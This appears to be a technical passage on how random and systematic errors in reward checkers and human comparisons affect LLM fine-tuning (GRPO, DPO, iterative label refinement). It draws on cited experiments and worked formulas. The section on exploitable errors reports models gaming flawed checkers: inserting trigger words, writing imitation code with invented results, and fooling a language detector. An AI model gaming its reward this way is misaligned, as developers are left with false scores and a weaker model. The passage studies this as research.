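Random mistakes in feedback slow the second stage of training but seldom reverse it. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do far more harm, because the model can learn to write whatever the checker wrongly rewards. If the flawed demonstrations and the feedback come from the same source, its comparisons may be more useful for repairing the demonstrations than for training the model directly.

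### Feedback as a binary label

Label-noise theory fits feedback better than it fits demonstrations. Its best-known results are for two labels, and feedback often has only two: a checker marks an answer "right" or "wrong", and a comparison says "A is better" or "B is better". The input is a finished answer or a pair of them, so a wrong verdict doesn't corrupt any text that follows. It also doesn't matter how many good answers a prompt has, since each answer gets its own verdict.

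Most classical label-noise theory assumes that the inputs come from a fixed source. That assumption fits worse in a second feedback stage, where the inputs are answers the model writes and training changes what it writes. A type of answer that the checker misjudges may make up one in a thousand of the model's answers at first and nearly all of them later.

People's comparisons are also noisy. When two of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students compared the same pair of answers, they made the same choice 59% of the time and opposite choices 19% of the time. In the remaining cases, only one of them had a preference.

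### What random errors do to a reward

Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0. The checker accepts a share a of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share b of right ones (false negatives). A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one 1 − b, which gives

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 30% of right ones (b), wrong answers score 0.1 on average and right ones 0.7. Right answers still score higher as long as a + b is below 1, the same condition Natarajan and colleagues found for correcting binary labels. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the constant a cancels and only the gap between right and wrong answers matters, which the grader's errors reduce from 1 to 0.6.

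Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training. In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer to a prompt changes at a rate proportional to

−(1 − a − b) × p²(1 − p)² / s

where s is the standard deviation of the checker's scores. If a + b is below 1, wrong answers die out. At exactly 1 training has no direction, and above 1 wrong answers take over. Below 1, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. False negatives slow the final phase most. Without them, p eventually falls with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps leave a hundredth of the errors. With them, ten times as many steps leave a tenth.

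The end point does change if training also keeps the model close to its starting point. In the earlier formula for the odds of a right answer, random errors shrink the exponent from 1/c to (1 − a − b)/c, where a larger c keeps the model closer. For c = 0.2, a model that starts with a 20% chance of the right answer ends at 97% without errors but only 75% when a + b is one half, however long it trains. Halving c would restore the 97%, but the developer would have to know the error rates to choose it.

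Training budgets are limited too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, compares results from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. When a + b was 0.7, the model's final score was 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker.

### How much random noise models tolerate

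Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In a random 20% of the groups of answers, they reversed every test result for every answer. The model's final score was within one point of the 89.0 it reached without noise, and within about two points at 30% noise. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, the score fell substantially.

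Reversing the results of individual answers was more harmful. At a rate of only 10%, it lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. One reason may be its effect on groups in which every answer is right. If a checker reverses every result in such a group, the results are still equal, so GRPO doesn't change the model. If it reverses only one, GRPO penalises a right answer. At 10% noise, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one reversal.

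Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse when a + b is 0.6.

Results for Qwen models on this benchmark may overstate noise tolerance. Completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, so many of the problems were probably in its pretraining data. Its improvement under random rewards is therefore poor evidence that it learned from those rewards.

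### Correcting for flipped comparisons

For each pair of answers in DPO's training data, let h be the log of the factor by which training has raised the probability of answer A, minus the same quantity for answer B. The model's implied probability that A is better is

1 / (1 + e^(−βh))

where β plays the same role as c. The DPO loss is minus the log of the probability that this formula gives to the recorded choice.

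*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each choice is reversed with a known probability ε, independently of the pair. It applies Natarajan and colleagues' backward correction to the DPO loss, with the recorded choice as the label and ε as the noise rate.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for a simplified class of models, the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does for labels. To test the method, they reversed 40% of 10,000 comparisons and trained GPT-2-large on the full set to write positive film reviews. A separate classifier scored the model's reviews from 0 to 1.

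| Comparisons and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss, an earlier remedy, adds ε times the loss on the opposite choice, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it. If A is always better and 40% of choices are reversed, the ordinary loss fits a probability of 60% for A, the conservative loss 52%, and the corrected loss 100%.

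Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected loss also makes every update larger, by adding ε/(1 − 2ε) to its weight. At 40% noise (ε = 0.4), this adds 2 to a weight that would otherwise be between 0 and 1. Updates from reversed comparisons grow too, but if the reversals are random, the correct updates outnumber them. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong answer on some kind of prompt, the correction pushes the model harder towards their mistake.

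The guarantee also depends on the SFT model, because DPO in this setting learns from pairs of responses that the SFT model wrote. These responses must be varied enough to show what makes an answer good. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), adding poor responses to the SFT data substantially lowered the reward that DPO reached, even though the comparisons were the same.

Researchers have since adapted the correction to GRPO. One version that Gupta and Joshi describe needs only the false-negative rate. The developer estimates this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the correction raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

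A correction based on average error rates can miss how errors cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that if a checker misjudges one answer in a group, it is more likely to misjudge the others. The paper suggests that this mostly gives whole groups identical scores, which removes their training signal. Having several checkers vote doesn't address the clustering, because it occurs among one checker's verdicts on different answers. Some of the clustering may arise because certain questions are harder than others.

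### Errors a model can learn to exploit

A systematic error gives the model a pattern to imitate, whereas a random error doesn't, because no feature of an answer makes a random error more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models to add and subtract long decimals. They started with an exact checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

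| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

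Systematic false negatives did little damage here because the models learned to avoid the rejected layout. Even a checker that rejected everything in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by repeating English words.

Systematic false positives were worse. Once nearly every answer contained "Certainly", nearly all earned full marks, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and progress stopped. The word itself did no harm, since the reasoning after it was mostly sound. To include the word "python", however, the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and training reinforced this until they could barely do arithmetic.

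Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model uses the trigger before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. When those answers are worse, a common trigger leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

The average error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, yet the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low. Using an exact checker on one step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two.

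Similar failures occur without planted errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge model tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". But models don't exploit every flaw in a checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives in the unit tests that come with a standard set of Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false positives raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps.

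A mistake that the checker shares with the demonstrators is especially easy to exploit, because the model already makes it. If the answer key repeats the contractors' usual mistake on tables headed "in thousands", a and b are both 100% on those prompts, so the factor 1 − a − b is −1. With c = 0.2, the probability of the right answer falls from 20% to about 0.2%. The checker's average accuracy over all prompts can still be excellent.

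Gupta and Joshi report an experiment close to this case, by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who replaced reference answers with wrong ones the model had produced. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A noise correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

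### When one weak source supplies both stages

The experiments so far corrupt the feedback but usually start from a model that wasn't trained on equally flawed demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) made both the demonstrations and the feedback unreliable in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset's prompts and had it write demonstrations for the other half. They also trained a version of the same small model to choose the better of two answers. They then trained a larger model on the small model's demonstrations with SFT and on its comparisons with DPO.

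The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), writing database queries, and following instructions while refusing harmful ones. In four combinations of task and model size, the larger model outperformed its supervisor after SFT, as in weak-to-strong experiments. It still performed far worse than a copy trained on correct demonstrations, so the second stage had much left to correct.

DPO produced little or no improvement. On GSM8K, with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy fell with each round of DPO. Three variants, including the corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, at best slowed the decline. Only iterative label refinement (ILR), the researchers' own method, produced substantial gains.

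| Method | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| DPO with a squared loss (IPO) | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| DPO with the conservative loss | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

These DPO figures already allow for poor feedback, since Ye and colleagues used only the 15% of comparisons the small model was most confident about. When they used all the comparisons, accuracy after one round of DPO was only 32%. DPO did improve the student when they replaced the small model's choices with correct ones, even after SFT on the flawed demonstrations, so the comparisons were a large part of the problem.

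Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization, pursuing a flawed measure of quality so far that true quality falls. DPO limits this by penalising departures from the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were correct. When they were unreliable, a weak penalty made the model worse, while a strong one kept it too close to an SFT model that was also full of errors. Only a narrow range of settings in between improved the model.

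No penalty setting solves this, as the formula for the odds shows. Suppose the judge is always right about table prompts, where the SFT model is right 20% of the time, but always wrong about dates, where the model is right 80% of the time. A weak penalty of c = 0.2 raises accuracy on tables to 97% but lowers it on dates to 3%. A strong penalty of c = 3 keeps accuracy on dates at 74% but raises it on tables to only 26%. The same penalty applies to both kinds of prompt, and the developer doesn't know which kind the judge gets wrong.

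### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

ILR uses the same kind of feedback to change the data instead of the model. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each by SFT.
2. Have each model write a new answer to every prompt in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
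4. Replace demonstrations where the annotator prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident choices and stopping at 15% of the dataset.
5. Train a fresh model by SFT on the updated dataset.

The split in the first two steps, called cross-labelling, means that each replacement comes from a model trained on the other half of the data, which can only answer from what it learned elsewhere. A model that had trained on the same prompt might have memorised the mistake in its demonstration and would then repeat it.

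Each round of ILR starts again from the pretrained model, so the result isn't tied to the first SFT model, and ILR can change the model's behaviour more than a heavily penalised DPO run can. A wrong comparison also does limited damage, because it puts one bad answer into the data and the other answers may outweigh it during SFT.

Ye and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. Performance fell on every task when they replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking for comparisons, so even unreliable feedback was useful. DPO still got worse from round to round when they gave it either cross-labelled answers or comparisons with the original demonstrations. A cap of 5% improved the data too slowly, and caps above 15% made progress less stable.

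They then replaced the small model with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, spending one to two minutes on each. Others compared answers, spending about 30 seconds per pair. The workers could not look anything up, so someone who had never heard of a "random forest", a machine-learning method, would have had to guess from the name. In two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, ILR outperformed both SFT on the workers' demonstrations and DPO. The cap was 10%, which had worked best in the first round.

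All the preference methods in the study belong to the DPO family. Ye and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, so their results don't show that every method of learning from comparisons fails under these conditions. In the simulations, the judge shared the demonstrator's pretraining and half of the correct data, which probably made the two more alike than two groups of contractors would be.

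### Is better than half enough?

Ye and colleagues argue that refinement works if annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. A short calculation shows when this is true. Only comparisons between a right and a wrong answer affect the accuracy of the data. Let u be the share of prompts where the new answer is right and the old one wrong, v the share where the reverse is true, and g the probability that the annotator chooses correctly. One round without a cap changes the share of correct demonstrations by

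u × g − v × (1 − g)

This is positive when g is above v/(u + v). The threshold is one half only if u and v are equal, which means the new answers are as accurate as the old ones. Annotators need to be right more than a third of the time if u is twice v, and more than two thirds of the time if v is twice u.

The condition must also hold for each kind of prompt separately. Suppose annotators choose correctly 75% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 20% of the time on tables in thousands, which make up a tenth of the data. At the start, 80% of ordinary demonstrations are right and 20% of those for tables. Annotators then choose correctly in 69.5% of the comparisons that matter, well above one half. If new answers are always as accurate as the current demonstrations of the same kind, refinement without a cap has these effects:

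| Correct demonstrations | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 80% | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Tables in thousands | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| All prompts | 74% | 80% | 84% | 88% |

The dataset improves in every round while nearly all the correct answers to table prompts disappear. A cap would slow this down but not reverse it. ILR accepts the most confident choices first, so if annotators who overlook the heading are surer of 870 than of their other choices, a cap could even favour the mistake.
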